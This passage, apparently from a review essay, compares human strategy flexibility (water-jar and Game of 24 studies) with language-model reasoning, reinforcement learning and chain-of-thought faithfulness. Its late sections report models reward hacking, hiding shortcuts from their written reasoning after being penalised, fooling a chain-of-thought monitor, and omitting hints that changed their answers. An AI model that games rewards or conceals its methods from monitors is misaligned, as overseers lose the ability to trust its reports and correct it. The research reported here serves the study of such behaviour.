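The group with ten practice problems also shows that people can know a method without using it. Everyone in that group solved the problem that required the short method, so they all knew it. Minutes later, only 60% used it on both of the remaining problems.

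The education researchers Jon Star and Bethany Rittle-Johnson draw the same distinction in algebra. To solve 3(x + 1) = 15, a pupil can multiply out the bracket, which gives 3x + 3 = 15, or divide both sides by 3, which gives x + 1 = 5 straight away. A pupil may produce the shortcut when a teacher asks for a second method but still multiply out the next bracket from habit. Asking for a second method therefore tests the pupil's repertoire, but researchers can measure strategy selection only by seeing which method the pupil uses unprompted.

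### Whether keeping the long method is a mistake

Shulman pointed out that someone with a practised routine can solve a water-jar problem in a few seconds. Looking for a shortcut would probably take more time than the shortcut would save.

Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, express this kind of trade as a formula for the *value of computation* (VOC), which is what a solver can expect to gain from using a strategy after subtracting the cost of the time it takes:

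VOC(s, p) = E[U | s, p] − γ × E[T | s, p]

Here s is the strategy, p is the problem, E[U | s, p] is the average value of the result, and E[T | s, p] is the average time taken. The constant γ is the value the solver could otherwise have gained in each unit of time. Accuracy affects the average value of the result. For example, if a right answer is worth 10 points and a wrong one nothing, a strategy that is right 90% of the time has an average value of 9 points.

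Suppose a solution earns 10 points, minus 0.1 for each second it takes, and the long method takes ten seconds and always works. Its value is 10 − 1 = 9. Another solver first spends eight seconds looking for a shortcut. Half the time the search succeeds, and the shortcut takes four seconds. Otherwise this solver goes back to the long method. The average time is 8 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 15 seconds, so the value is 8.5, and not looking is better. If looking took two seconds, the value would be 9.1, and looking would be slightly better.

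Binz and Schulz (2021), in *Reconstructing the Einstellung effect*, used a related model to reanalyse Luchins's original data. The simulated solver avoids unnecessary pouring, avoids hard thinking, and learns which methods have usually worked. The model reproduced the whole range of Luchins's results, including the effect of time pressure, only when it had all three tendencies.

This is a good argument that keeping a long method that works can be sensible, but it is less reassuring for the 28, 76, 3 problem. A solver whose method has just worked seven times in a row has reason to expect it to work again, but here the habit can make the solver miss the answer, not just take a few seconds longer.

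Saving effort also can't explain why people miss a shortcut while they are looking for one. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, showed chess players a position with a well-known checkmate in five moves and a less familiar one in three, and asked them for the shortest checkmate. The players quickly found the familiar checkmate and said they were looking for a shorter one, but many never found it. Something similar happens with the water jars. *Using position rather than color at the traffic light* describes recordings of people thinking aloud who kept starting with the wrong jar even as they searched for an alternative. In an eye-tracking experiment, people who failed to switch kept their attention on the parts of the old solution.

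Habit can also persist when the longer method clearly takes more effort. Shulman let ten hungry rats learn a short, direct path to food, then used a harness to make each one take a long zigzag path about fifty times. Without the harness, the rats still took the long path much more often than they had at first. Rats are weak evidence about people doing arithmetic, but the water-jar experiments can't show whether people would also keep using a method that takes much more effort, because a few extra pours take so little.

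### How people choose a strategy

People respond to how much time and effort a strategy takes and how well it works, at least in simple decisions. John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson showed this in 1988 in an experiment that Lieder and Griffiths describe. Participants chose between gambles that paid different amounts for the same set of possible outcomes. A thorough strategy is to work out the average payoff of each gamble, while a quick heuristic is to compare only the payoffs for the most probable outcome. Each payoff stayed hidden until a participant clicked on it, so the experimenters could see which ones people looked at.

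People focused more on the most probable outcome when they had only 15 seconds, and when that outcome was so much more likely than the rest that ignoring them did little harm. The different kinds of problem came in random order and participants received no feedback, so they were adjusting their strategy from one problem to the next without learning during the experiment which strategy worked best.

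People may choose strategies by learning simple associations. When a strategy succeeds on a type of problem, its link to that type grows stronger, and the solver tends to use the strategy with the strongest link. People can't be working out the value of every strategy in full, because that would usually take longer than just using the most accurate one, and they would also have to decide how long to spend deciding. Siegler built a computer simulation of children's arithmetic in which this kind of learning guides the choice. The simulation's choices, and the way they changed with experience, were much like those of real children.

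Lieder and Griffiths argue that such associations are not enough, because many problems are new. They propose that people learn to predict how well and how fast each strategy will work from features that are easy to see, and choose the one with the best predicted value. People also sometimes try a strategy they are unsure about, since otherwise they would never find out whether it is better.

To compare the two views, the researchers taught 100 people two ways of sorting a list of numbers. Cocktail sort goes back and forth along the list, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, and is quick if the list is short or nearly sorted. Merge sort sorts small groups and combines them, and is quicker for a long list in nearly reverse order. Participants practised on lists of up to 32 numbers, then said which method they would use on new lists, some with as many as 64.

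Participants chose merge sort for 82% of the long, nearly reversed lists, but for only 30% of the long lists and 27% of the short lists that were nearly sorted. Overall, 83% of participants chose merge sort more often when it was faster than when it was slower. In simulations, the feature-based model did so 70.5% of the time and the best associative model 59%, even though Lieder and Griffiths had tailored the associative model's categories to the experiment.

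The experiment gives stronger evidence that people use the features of a problem than that they weigh reward against time. When Lieder and Griffiths removed the features from their model, it no longer matched people's choices in either the sorting task or the gambles. When they removed the rule that weighs reward against time, the model no longer matched people's choices in sorting but still matched them well in the gambles. People also chose better than the model, perhaps because they could reason that a reversed list would need many swaps.

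Associations may well be enough for single-digit arithmetic, where a child meets the same few sums repeatedly, but they help much less on a problem the solver has never seen. The two views can be combined. *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks* describes simulated players in a game where they must work out what an ambiguous message refers to. The players learn from feedback which strategies are worth the effort. This model matched human results better than similar models did, though not perfectly. Players who reacted more strongly to negative feedback adapted faster.

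### One perfect method, or many used at random

A computer can solve every solvable Game of 24 puzzle by trying all 3,888 sequences of moves. It has only one strategy, so it isn't flexible, but it doesn't need to be for this game. With eight numbers instead of four, there are about 444 billion sequences. Trying a million sequences a second would take about five days, and a solver who could work backward from a likely last step might finish much sooner. So whether a method "always works" depends on which problems the solver will face and how much time it has.

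The opposite case is a solver that has several methods but chooses among them at random. Suppose method A succeeds 90% of the time and method B 30% on half the problems in a test, and these figures are reversed on the other half. Suppose also that solvers can tell when an answer is wrong, and that failing with one method doesn't make failure with the other more likely.

| Solver | Problems solved | Average number of methods tried |
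|---|---|---|
| Always uses A | 60% | 1 |
| Picks one at random | 60% | 1 |
| Picks the one that suits the problem | 90% | 1 |
| Picks at random and switches after a failure | 93% | 1.4 |
| Picks the one that suits and switches after a failure | 93% | 1.1 |

A solver who picks between two methods at random and never switches gains nothing from knowing the second one. If that solver switches when a method fails, they solve more problems than someone who always chooses well but never switches. If both solvers switch, they solve the same number of problems, but the one who chooses well uses less effort. A test that allows unlimited attempts and counts only right answers would therefore give them the same score, although only one of them chooses methods to suit the problem.

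Switching also depends on noticing a failure. Someone solving a water-jar problem can add up the amounts and see that they don't make 25. A person who has misread a physics problem may get a plausible number and have no reason to try anything else.

### Flexibility and similar abilities

Breadth of skill means being able to solve many kinds of problem. The General Problem Solver had some breadth because it could solve both the Tower of Hanoi and proofs in logic, but it used means-ends analysis for all of them. A person who knows only one routine each for long division, quadratic equations and simple interest also has breadth, but has no choice of method within any of these subjects.

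Skill in one subject doesn't guarantee flexibility either. The chess players who missed the shorter checkmate were experts, and their knowledge quickly brought the familiar one to mind. But Bilalić and colleagues also found that this effect was weaker in stronger players. Practising one method on near-identical problems, as the water-jar students did, seems to make people more rigid, while years of varied experience can also give them alternatives.

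Creativity involves producing something new and useful. The first tennis organiser to count eliminated players instead of comparing draws was being creative. Another organiser who learns this method and uses it only where it fits is being flexible without inventing anything. Flexibility and creativity overlap when none of a solver's known strategies works. A participant who has never thought of A − C has to discover it to solve the 28, 76, 3 problem, so someone could fail because of a small repertoire, a poor choice of strategy or a lack of new ideas.

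Robustness to rewording means performing equally well when only the description of a problem changes, such as when a water-jar problem mentions buckets instead of jars. Flexibility means changing the method when the problem itself changes, even if the wording hardly does. In the riddle about the cowboy, replacing "Friday" with "Monday" changes one word but removes the need for a trick. A solver who still looks for one has failed to adapt to a different problem, rather than been confused by new wording.

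In task-switching experiments, the experimenter announces the change. A child sorts cards by colour and is then told to sort them by shape. Many young children keep using the old rule, much as people keep using the old method in the water-jar task. But the child only has to follow a new instruction, while someone doing the water-jar task has to notice unprompted that another method would be better. Practice may also affect the two tasks differently. Crooks and McNeil found in their own experiment that more practice made students less flexible, but they cite card-sorting research in which the number of cards children sorted before the change did not affect how often they kept to the old rule. The children were much younger than the students, so age could also explain the difference.

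## How language models reason step by step

To switch methods, a language model has to try one, find that it fails and start another within a single answer. Writing out its steps in a chain of thought gives it room to do this. It also lets the model solve problems that it could not solve by answering immediately, partly for mathematical reasons.

### Why written steps help

Most language models are *transformers*, networks with a fixed number of layers. To produce one token, the model passes the text so far through every layer once. A layer can do many calculations at the same time, but a calculation that needs the result of another has to happen in a later layer. A hard question therefore gets no more consecutive steps per token than an easy one.

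Suppose someone lists a long series of rearrangements of five cards and asks for the final order. Each rearrangement acts on the result of the one before, so a model that answers immediately has too few layers to apply them all. If it writes down the order after each rearrangement, it can read the latest order from its own text and only has to apply the next rearrangement.

Li, Liu and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024). With T written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can compute anything that a circuit of T simple logic gates can. Without written steps, it can solve only problems that take a fixed number of parallel stages, and complexity theorists widely believe that the card problem is not one of them. But according to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), written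 steps add little power if their number grows only with the logarithm of the problem's length. The card problem needs about one step per rearrangement.

These proofs show only what some transformer could do. In *Ceiling of a Task*, Jiashu He, Jinxuan Fan and colleagues (2026) tested what trained models do by erasing their finished chains before they answered. Small transformers they had trained on problems like the card problem solved sequences of 8 to 128 rearrangements with their chains, but fell to chance without them. Larger reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters (adjustable internal values), lost 52 to 82 percentage points of accuracy on two sets of competition mathematics problems.

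Shuffling the sentences of a finished chain did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling its tokens reduced it as much as erasing the chain. Sentence order may still matter while the model is writing. Shuffling came only after the chain was complete, when it already contained the answer. When the model was given only the beginning of a chain, accuracy depended on how often that part already stated the answer. The model therefore needs the chain, although the chain may not be a full or accurate account of how the model reached its answer.

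### From prompts to reinforcement learning

Researchers saw that writing out steps helped language models solve problems before they had a theory of why. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which a model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of school word problems when it wrote out the steps, and 5.2% after training to give only the answer. In 2022 researchers found that they could get a model to write out steps without retraining it, by putting a few worked examples in the prompt or adding "let's think step by step". The worked examples helped even when their steps were incorrect.

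Prompts can also change which procedure a model uses. In *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wisniewski and colleagues (2025) tested the model Phi-4 on puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. When the prompt did not suggest a strategy, in 88% of the answers they checked, the model assumed that someone was telling the truth, or lying, and worked out the consequences. When the prompt described one of three other strategies, the model followed it in 55% to 81% of its answers. It could therefore use procedures that it rarely used unprompted, much like the water-jar students who knew the short method but kept using the long one.

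Prompting has limits. *StyleBench* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five styles of reasoning on 15 models, using tasks that included the Game of 24. Styles that explore several branches helped on open-ended puzzles, but smaller models could not carry out these styles and often guessed too early.

Since 2024, developers have trained models to reason at length, starting with OpenAI's o1, followed by R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They use *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which the model makes several attempts at a problem and a program checks each final answer but not the intermediate steps. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely.

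A widely used version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares attempts at the same problem:

A = (r − m) / s

Here r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, m is the average reward over the group, s is the standard deviation, and A determines how strongly training encourages or discourages an attempt. If two of eight attempts are right, m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so A is 1.73 for each right attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the rewards are the same, so the model has no difference to learn from.

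*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) calls this kind of reinforcement learning the standard way to produce strong chains of thought, but notes that it only works where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and competitive programming. Developers were still using reinforcement learning in 2026, and some work, such as *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), aimed to produce more efficient reasoning on a wider range of tasks.

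### Which habits training rewards

Rewarding only final answers can still change how a model searches. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied this with Countdown, a relative of the Game of 24 in which the target varies. From 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, a player can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The researchers looked for four habits in the models' chains of thought, which in this puzzle might look like this:

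- checking: working out that 30 + 25 − 3 × 4 is 43, which is too high
- backtracking: giving up on that and starting again from 30 − 25
- setting a subgoal: deciding to make 8 first
- working backward: seeing that 32 = 8 × 4, so the other three numbers must make 8

"Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners" compares two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, trained with the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning on the number game Countdown. Both began with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%. Even before this training, Qwen's answers contained more of four habits: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backward from the goal.

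Gandhi and colleagues tested whether the habits caused the difference by training Llama on sample Countdown attempts that another model had written, then repeating the reinforcement learning. Llama did about as well as Qwen or better when the samples included backtracking. When the samples had an empty chain of thought, or one full of meaningless filler, its score stayed at about 30% to 35%, so longer answers alone did not help. Samples that showed the habits but reached wrong answers worked as well as those with correct answers.

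When the samples contained all four habits, training made checking and backtracking more common, and setting subgoals and working backward rarer. Setting subgoals or working backward survived if the samples combined it only with backtracking. Trial and error takes little effort in Countdown, which may be why it displaced the other habits. The score rose while the model came to rely on fewer habits, so a higher score after training is not evidence of greater flexibility.

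Late in training, Qwen also stopped commenting on its attempts. Earlier, it wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high", but later it just tried combinations until one worked. This resembles the way people stop recalling instructions as a skill becomes routine. Counting phrases in a chain of thought can therefore miss checking that the model still does.

The experiment used two small models and one game, and a language model identified the habits. But researchers have kept using the four categories, and *Apriel-Reasoner* sorts the steps of its 2026 model into them.

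### Knowledge, routines and heuristics inside the model

Models learn both facts and ways of working through problems mainly from pre-training. Gandhi and colleagues examined 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web text and found that checking and backtracking were rare even in these. They then trained Llama further on documents rich in the four habits, rewritten as questions with worked answers. After reinforcement learning, this model did about as well as Qwen on Countdown. A version trained on mathematical documents with few of the habits improved much less.

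In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) had more control over what their model had learned, because they trained a small transformer from scratch on an invented system of rules. One rule might turn "ae" into "c", and another "bc" into "a". The model had to reduce a long string of letters to a single target letter, and it was rewarded only for ending on the right one.

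At first, reinforcement learning made the model better at using single rules. Later, the model began to merge rules, for instance by turning "bae" straight into "a" without first writing "bc". By the end of training, most of the merged steps it used were ones it had used before. This is close to how practised routines form in Anderson's theory.

The merging depended on the pre-training data. Models trained on many reductions in a row learned to merge steps. A model trained on about as many reductions, but with fewer of them in unbroken sequences, mostly did not. As with Gandhi and colleagues' documents, the model needed examples of a procedure, and learning the separate rules was not enough.

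Models carry out some routines without writing down the steps. For example, a model usually writes the sum of two small numbers at once, so researchers have to look at the activity inside the network to see how it adds. Nikankin and colleagues (2024) found that models do arithmetic with many small heuristics rather than a single procedure. Each heuristic responds to a pattern in the numbers, such as one of them falling in a certain range, and makes the matching answers more likely. The heuristics together usually produce the right answer, though none determines it alone.

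In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found a similar division of labour in one of those models. When it adds 36 and 59, one path through the network estimates the size of the sum while another computes its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Combining the two results gives 95. A person working on paper would instead add the units, carry the one and add the tens. The model's method also differs from Logan's race between memories, in which the fastest memory supplies the whole answer, because each path supplies only part of it.

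Reinforcement learning may leave much of this internal mechanism unchanged. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning improves a model's behaviour by making some outputs more likely than others, and does not change how the network represents errors in arithmetic reasoning. But *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were close to zero early in training and clearly active by the end. Both findings could be right, since they concern different parts of what a network represents.

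### Whether reinforcement learning adds strategies

If training only makes a model's existing methods more likely, it can improve the model's score without enlarging its repertoire. Researchers usually study this with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each independent attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

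In a hypothetical test of two problems, a model solves the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 2% before reinforcement learning. Afterwards, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Average pass@k before training | Average pass@k after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 10 | 42% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

With one attempt, the trained model looks far better. With a hundred, the original model wins because it occasionally solves both problems.

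Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models on mathematics, programming and visual problems. On one mathematics benchmark, a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128 before reinforcement learning than after it. On another, the original model could solve nearly all the problems that a trained model could. The original model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning makes good solutions easier to find but adds no fundamentally new ones. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's chains of thought did let it solve more problems.

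One objection is that pass@k counts lucky guesses. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) had another language model judge the reasoning and counted only attempts in which both the reasoning and the answer were right. By this measure, the trained model did better than the base model at every k up to 1,024.

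Luck probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, though. Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to 25 school-level problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one solution with correct reasoning for 24 of them. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass every test by chance.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@k often falls at large k after reinforcement learning but argue that the average hides real gains. They followed problems that a model had failed in all 256 attempts before this training. The model began solving some of them during training but stopped solving a larger number of other problems. Failing all 256 attempts doesn't prove that the model couldn't solve a problem, because a model that succeeds once in 500 attempts on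 average would still fail all 256 about 60% of the time.

Chen and colleagues blame the losses on training with problems that the model can already solve. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the chance that 256 attempts all fail is (7/8)^256, or about one in 700 trillion. More training on that problem can't noticeably raise pass@256, but it makes the model repeat its most common solutions more often. When the researchers trained the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, making those failed attempts less likely, its pass@256 on harder benchmarks rose above the original model's.

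They then built a training method that concentrates on such problems. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition with only 30 problems, pass@256 was 53% (16 problems) for the original model, 47% (14) after ordinary GRPO and 63% (19) after the new method.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence that training can add new abilities. The researchers wrote puzzles in a new programming language, based on a game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry, so that no model could have seen the solutions before. On one family of puzzles, a model with 4 billion parameters solved nothing in 128 attempts per problem. Rewarding only complete solutions taught it nothing because there were none to reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and later switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about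 450 training steps after the switch, the model solved under 1% of the puzzles. Its success rate then rose sharply to nearly 100%.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the set-up. With easier problems or weaker training methods, it mostly improved what the model could already do. Across their programming tasks, trained models handled harder versions of familiar problems and new combinations of skills, but did poorly when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

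In Abdulsalam and colleagues' letter puzzles, the original model solved none of the hardest problems in 1,024 attempts, while the trained model solved them reliably within 16. They repeated the comparison with a larger model, Qwen3-4B, which had to simplify logic circuits. The trained model again solved problems that the earlier version rarely solved even with 1,024 attempts. It also used a shortcut that training had never required, and did so correctly on seven of the nine circuits that tested it.

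But the researchers made these problems hard by limiting how much the model could write, so that a solution using only single steps would not fit. The original model might have solved more of them with a higher limit. A merged step may also be just a faster way to carry out the same procedure, which would make it a new routine but not a new strategy as defined here.

Sun and colleagues' puzzles show that reinforcement learning can sometimes take a model beyond its starting point. But ordinary training on final answers often makes a model more reliable and less varied, as Yue and colleagues found. These experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, which are much weaker than the best models of 2026, so the balance between these two effects may be different in the best models.

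Pass@k also does not measure how many strategies a model uses. A model might solve a problem on its hundredth attempt because it tried another method or because it avoided a mistake in the same method. Zhang and colleagues' results are ambiguous in the same way. Phi-4 solved 47% of the liar puzzles with an ordinary prompt, and at least one of the four strategy prompts succeeded on 83%. The increase may come from using several strategies, but four attempts with a single strategy would also solve more puzzles than one attempt.

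*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) reports that a model can learn the intended strategy on its training problems but fall back on a more brittle one in an unfamiliar domain.

Reinforcement learning can also train a model to choose between strategies. Guo and colleagues rewarded a model for right answers and subtracted a penalty for the tokens it used, much like the trade-off in Lieder and Griffiths's formula. This model learned to choose among styles of reasoning better than a second model, which had only imitated examples of good choices and had developed shallow preferences.

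### Tools and written code

A model can gain more strategies by using other software. It writes a program, the harness runs it and adds the output to the text, and the model continues from there. In the Game of 24, for instance, the model can write a short program that tries every sequence of moves. Because this solves the puzzle by exhaustive search, which would require a very long chain of thought without the program, it counts as a different strategy from searching selectively or working backward.

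Code also avoids a limit of written reasoning. A chain of thought needs new tokens for each step, but a few lines of code can repeat a step a million times. Running the code can also show that a method has failed, for example when the program gives the wrong output on a test case.

Access to tools changes what a test measures. Sun and colleagues point out that a model can solve many artificial mathematics problems by running Python code. In their own tasks, the answer is itself a program, so the model can't avoid the problem by leaving the calculation to code. Even with tools, a model may have to find a good method, because exhaustive search soon becomes too slow on larger problems.

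## What written reasoning reveals about people and models

When a model solves a problem by running a program, the code shows much of its method. A chain of thought is weaker evidence, because a model can reach an answer in ways that its text leaves out. People's descriptions of their own thinking have the same weakness. In the Game of 24, for example, a player who works backward from 4 × 6 may say only the calculations aloud and leave out the decisive step of working backward.

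### What people can report about their thinking

The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended think-aloud reports in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). They argued that people can report what they are attending to at that moment because it is in short-term memory. Someone already thinking "four plus eight is twelve" in words only has to say it. Putting a mental image into words takes extra time but should not change the order of the steps. Asking people to explain their steps is riskier, since having to justify a move may change how they think about it.

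The same theory predicts that people will leave out how they carry out a practised step, because it produces no intermediate results that they could notice and report. A child who adds 8 and 4 by counting can say "nine, ten, eleven, twelve", but an adult just says "twelve". Spoken thoughts therefore reveal more about a slow search than about recall or a practised routine.

Wurgaft and colleagues checked whether thinking aloud changes how people play the Game of 24. They compared people who thought aloud with 60 others who played some of the same puzzles without being asked to speak. The think-aloud group solved 49% of the puzzles and the others 53%, a difference that could be due to chance. Thinking aloud added about seven seconds to an average time of roughly two minutes.

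Both groups found the same puzzles hard. The success rates for each puzzle correlated at 0.79 between the groups, close to the 0.83 correlation between two random halves of the think-aloud group. This fits an earlier meta-analysis of 94 studies, which found no evidence that thinking aloud changes behaviour. The correlation doesn't prove that both groups used the same strategies, because a puzzle can be hard under more than one strategy.

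Silence was a bigger problem. The software reminded people to speak if they had been too quiet over the previous 20 seconds, but Wurgaft and colleagues still discarded 1,240 of 6,400 recordings because they contained nothing relevant. If people go quiet more often when they recall an answer than when they search for one, the remaining recordings will make search look more common than it is.

The best-known case against trusting people's explanations is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often don't know what caused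 their choice, so they give a reason that seems plausible.

Ericsson and Simon replied that such experiments ask people, usually after the event, about causes they never noticed. A shopper who never thought about an item's position has no memory of it to report. The two views are compatible if a researcher asks people only what they are thinking while they work, not why they did it. But even a good think-aloud report can miss an influence the person didn't notice, such as the swinging string in Maier's experiment.

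### Whether chains of thought mention what changed the answer

Researchers can test a model's chain of thought more directly than a person's written reasoning, because they can give the model the same question twice and change one thing. Suppose a model answers A to a multiple-choice question, but answers C when the prompt includes the hint "the answer is C". If this happens on many questions, the hint must be causing some of the changes. Researchers can then check how often the chain of thought mentions the hint.

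*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews such tests. In one from 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Much like the shoppers, the models left the pattern out of their chains of thought and instead gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

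Later reasoning models sometimes mention the hint. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In a different test, James Chua and Owain Evans measured 59% for R1, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a model without the same training in reasoning. R1's rates differ so much between the two studies that the result clearly depends on the test. All these models are much older than the best models of late 2026.

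A chain of thought can misrepresent the strategy a model used. In one of Anthropic's experiments, a model was given a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. It wrote what looked like a forward calculation, in which a cosine came out as 0.8 and the final answer as 4. Measurements of the network's internal activity showed that it had worked backward from the hint and chosen 0.8 because that would lead to 4. A researcher who coded the strategy from the text alone would have recorded forward calculation. Similarly, when researchers asked the Claude model that adds 36 and 59 along two internal paths how it had got the answer, it described the ordinary school method of carrying the one.

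Some omissions are easier to spot. A model working out the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 might write that the third side is 16, then add 5, 12 and 13 to get the correct perimeter of 30. The written reasoning leaves out how 16 was corrected to 13, so a reader can't tell whether the model recalculated the side or recalled that 5, 12 and 13 are the sides of a right-angled triangle.

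Barez and colleagues call a chain of thought *faithful* if it includes the important causes of the answer and correctly describes how they led to it. The answer must depend on the written steps, but the chain doesn't have to describe every calculation in the network. They conclude that, by this standard, a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's answer without further checks.

Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava argue that hint tests make chains of thought look less faithful than they are, because a chain that leaves out the hint may still contain steps that helped produce the answer. Their objection matters less when the goal is to identify the model's strategy. If the model copied its answer from the hint, copying was the decisive step, and a chain that leaves it out is misleading even if its other steps had some effect.

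Another way to test a chain is to delete or change a step and see whether the answer changes. If a model still gives 12 as the square root of 144 after researchers remove the line "144 = 12 × 12", it probably didn't need that line. But edited chains can be unlike anything the model would write, so the answer may change because the text is unusual rather than because the edited step mattered.

Chains of thought are more informative on hard problems. Defenders of their use point out that a model can't solve some problems without writing down intermediate results, so at least part of the text must contribute to the answer. The reasoning models that did much worse when He and colleagues erased their chains fit this argument. On an easy sum, a model can have the answer before it writes anything, so the steps may not contribute to it. Barez and colleagues accept that faithfulness may vary from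 task to task.

Barez and colleagues argue that it is fair to expect more of models than of people, even though people also give false reasons. They point out that researchers can look inside a model in a way they can't with a person, and that training can teach a model to keep its written reasoning separate from what it actually does, which people aren't normally trained to do.

### When training changes what a model admits

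Reinforcement learning can reward a model for *reward hacking*, which means taking a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the task as intended, such as writing a program that just returns the outputs needed to pass the tests. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to the model's written reasoning.

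Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, states that words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought that the model was cheating less. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

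In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the model wrote about shortcuts roughly as often at the end of training as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although the original run was small and Google did not use it for any released model. OpenAI researchers had seen a similar effect in 2025, when they rewarded models for chains of thought that looked harmless to a monitor. The models learned to write harmless-looking text but kept cheating.

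Even after the penalty, Google's model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so its chains of thought still had some use. But how much a chain reveals depends partly on what developers reward. A model rewarded for describing several strategies might learn to describe ones it doesn't use. Google cites its accidental penalty as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

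### What people say while playing the Game of 24

Despite these limits, traces can show things that scores don't. Wurgaft and colleagues' recordings show why some puzzles in the Game of 24 are so hard. People solved the 29 puzzles that required division in 20% of attempts, compared with 59% for the others. One example is 1, 5, 5 and 5, which makes 24 only as 5 × (5 − 1 ÷ 5).

Of the people who failed a puzzle that needed division, 47% never tried to divide. They all knew how, so they either didn't think of it or didn't expect it to help. Some may have considered division without mentioning it. Their wrong answers alone wouldn't distinguish them from people who tried division and still failed.

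People working on the same puzzle also tended to try the same sequences of two or three operations, much more often than a program that chose its moves at random. When they worked backward, they aimed for two numbers to multiply far more often than for two to add, perhaps because only four pairs of positive whole numbers multiply to 24, while many more add up to it.

The maps of these searches leave out some thoughts. One player's remark that "there has to be some multiplication here" rules out many moves, but it doesn't appear on the map because it is neither a calculation nor a particular intermediate goal. People often begin choosing a strategy with such a guess about what kind of solution to look for, so the maps could miss part of how they choose.

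Researchers can also compare people and models without interpreting their words. In *The Cost of Thinking Is Similar between Large Reasoning Models and Humans* (2025), Andrea de Varda and colleagues compared the time people take to solve problems with the number of tokens that reasoning models write, using seven kinds of reasoning task. Within each kind, models tended to write more tokens on the problems that took people longer. They also tended to write more on the kinds of task that took people longer overall.

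People and models tend to need more effort for the same problems, but this does not show that they solve them in the same way. A similar pattern would appear if they used quite different strategies that both needed more steps on harder problems. For example, adding two long numbers takes longer than adding two short ones, whether someone counts on their fingers or works in columns.

### Comparing people and models on 28 elements of reasoning

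The largest attempt to compare the content of human and model traces is by Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*. They drew up a list of 28 elements of reasoning from research in cognitive science and looked for them in about 192,000 model traces and 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud. The list has four parts:

- four properties that sound reasoning should have, such as not contradicting itself
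- five ways of controlling one's thinking, including choosing an approach, managing goals and judging progress
- seven ways of organising information, such as by cause or by order in time
- twelve operations, including checking a step, backtracking and working backward

For each trace, the language model GPT-4.1 marked the passages that showed an element. It then scored the element 0 if it was absent, 1 if it was partly present and 2 if it was clearly present. Longer traces contain more elements, so Li and colleagues adjusted the scores for length:

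adjusted score = score × log(368) / log(number of words in the trace)

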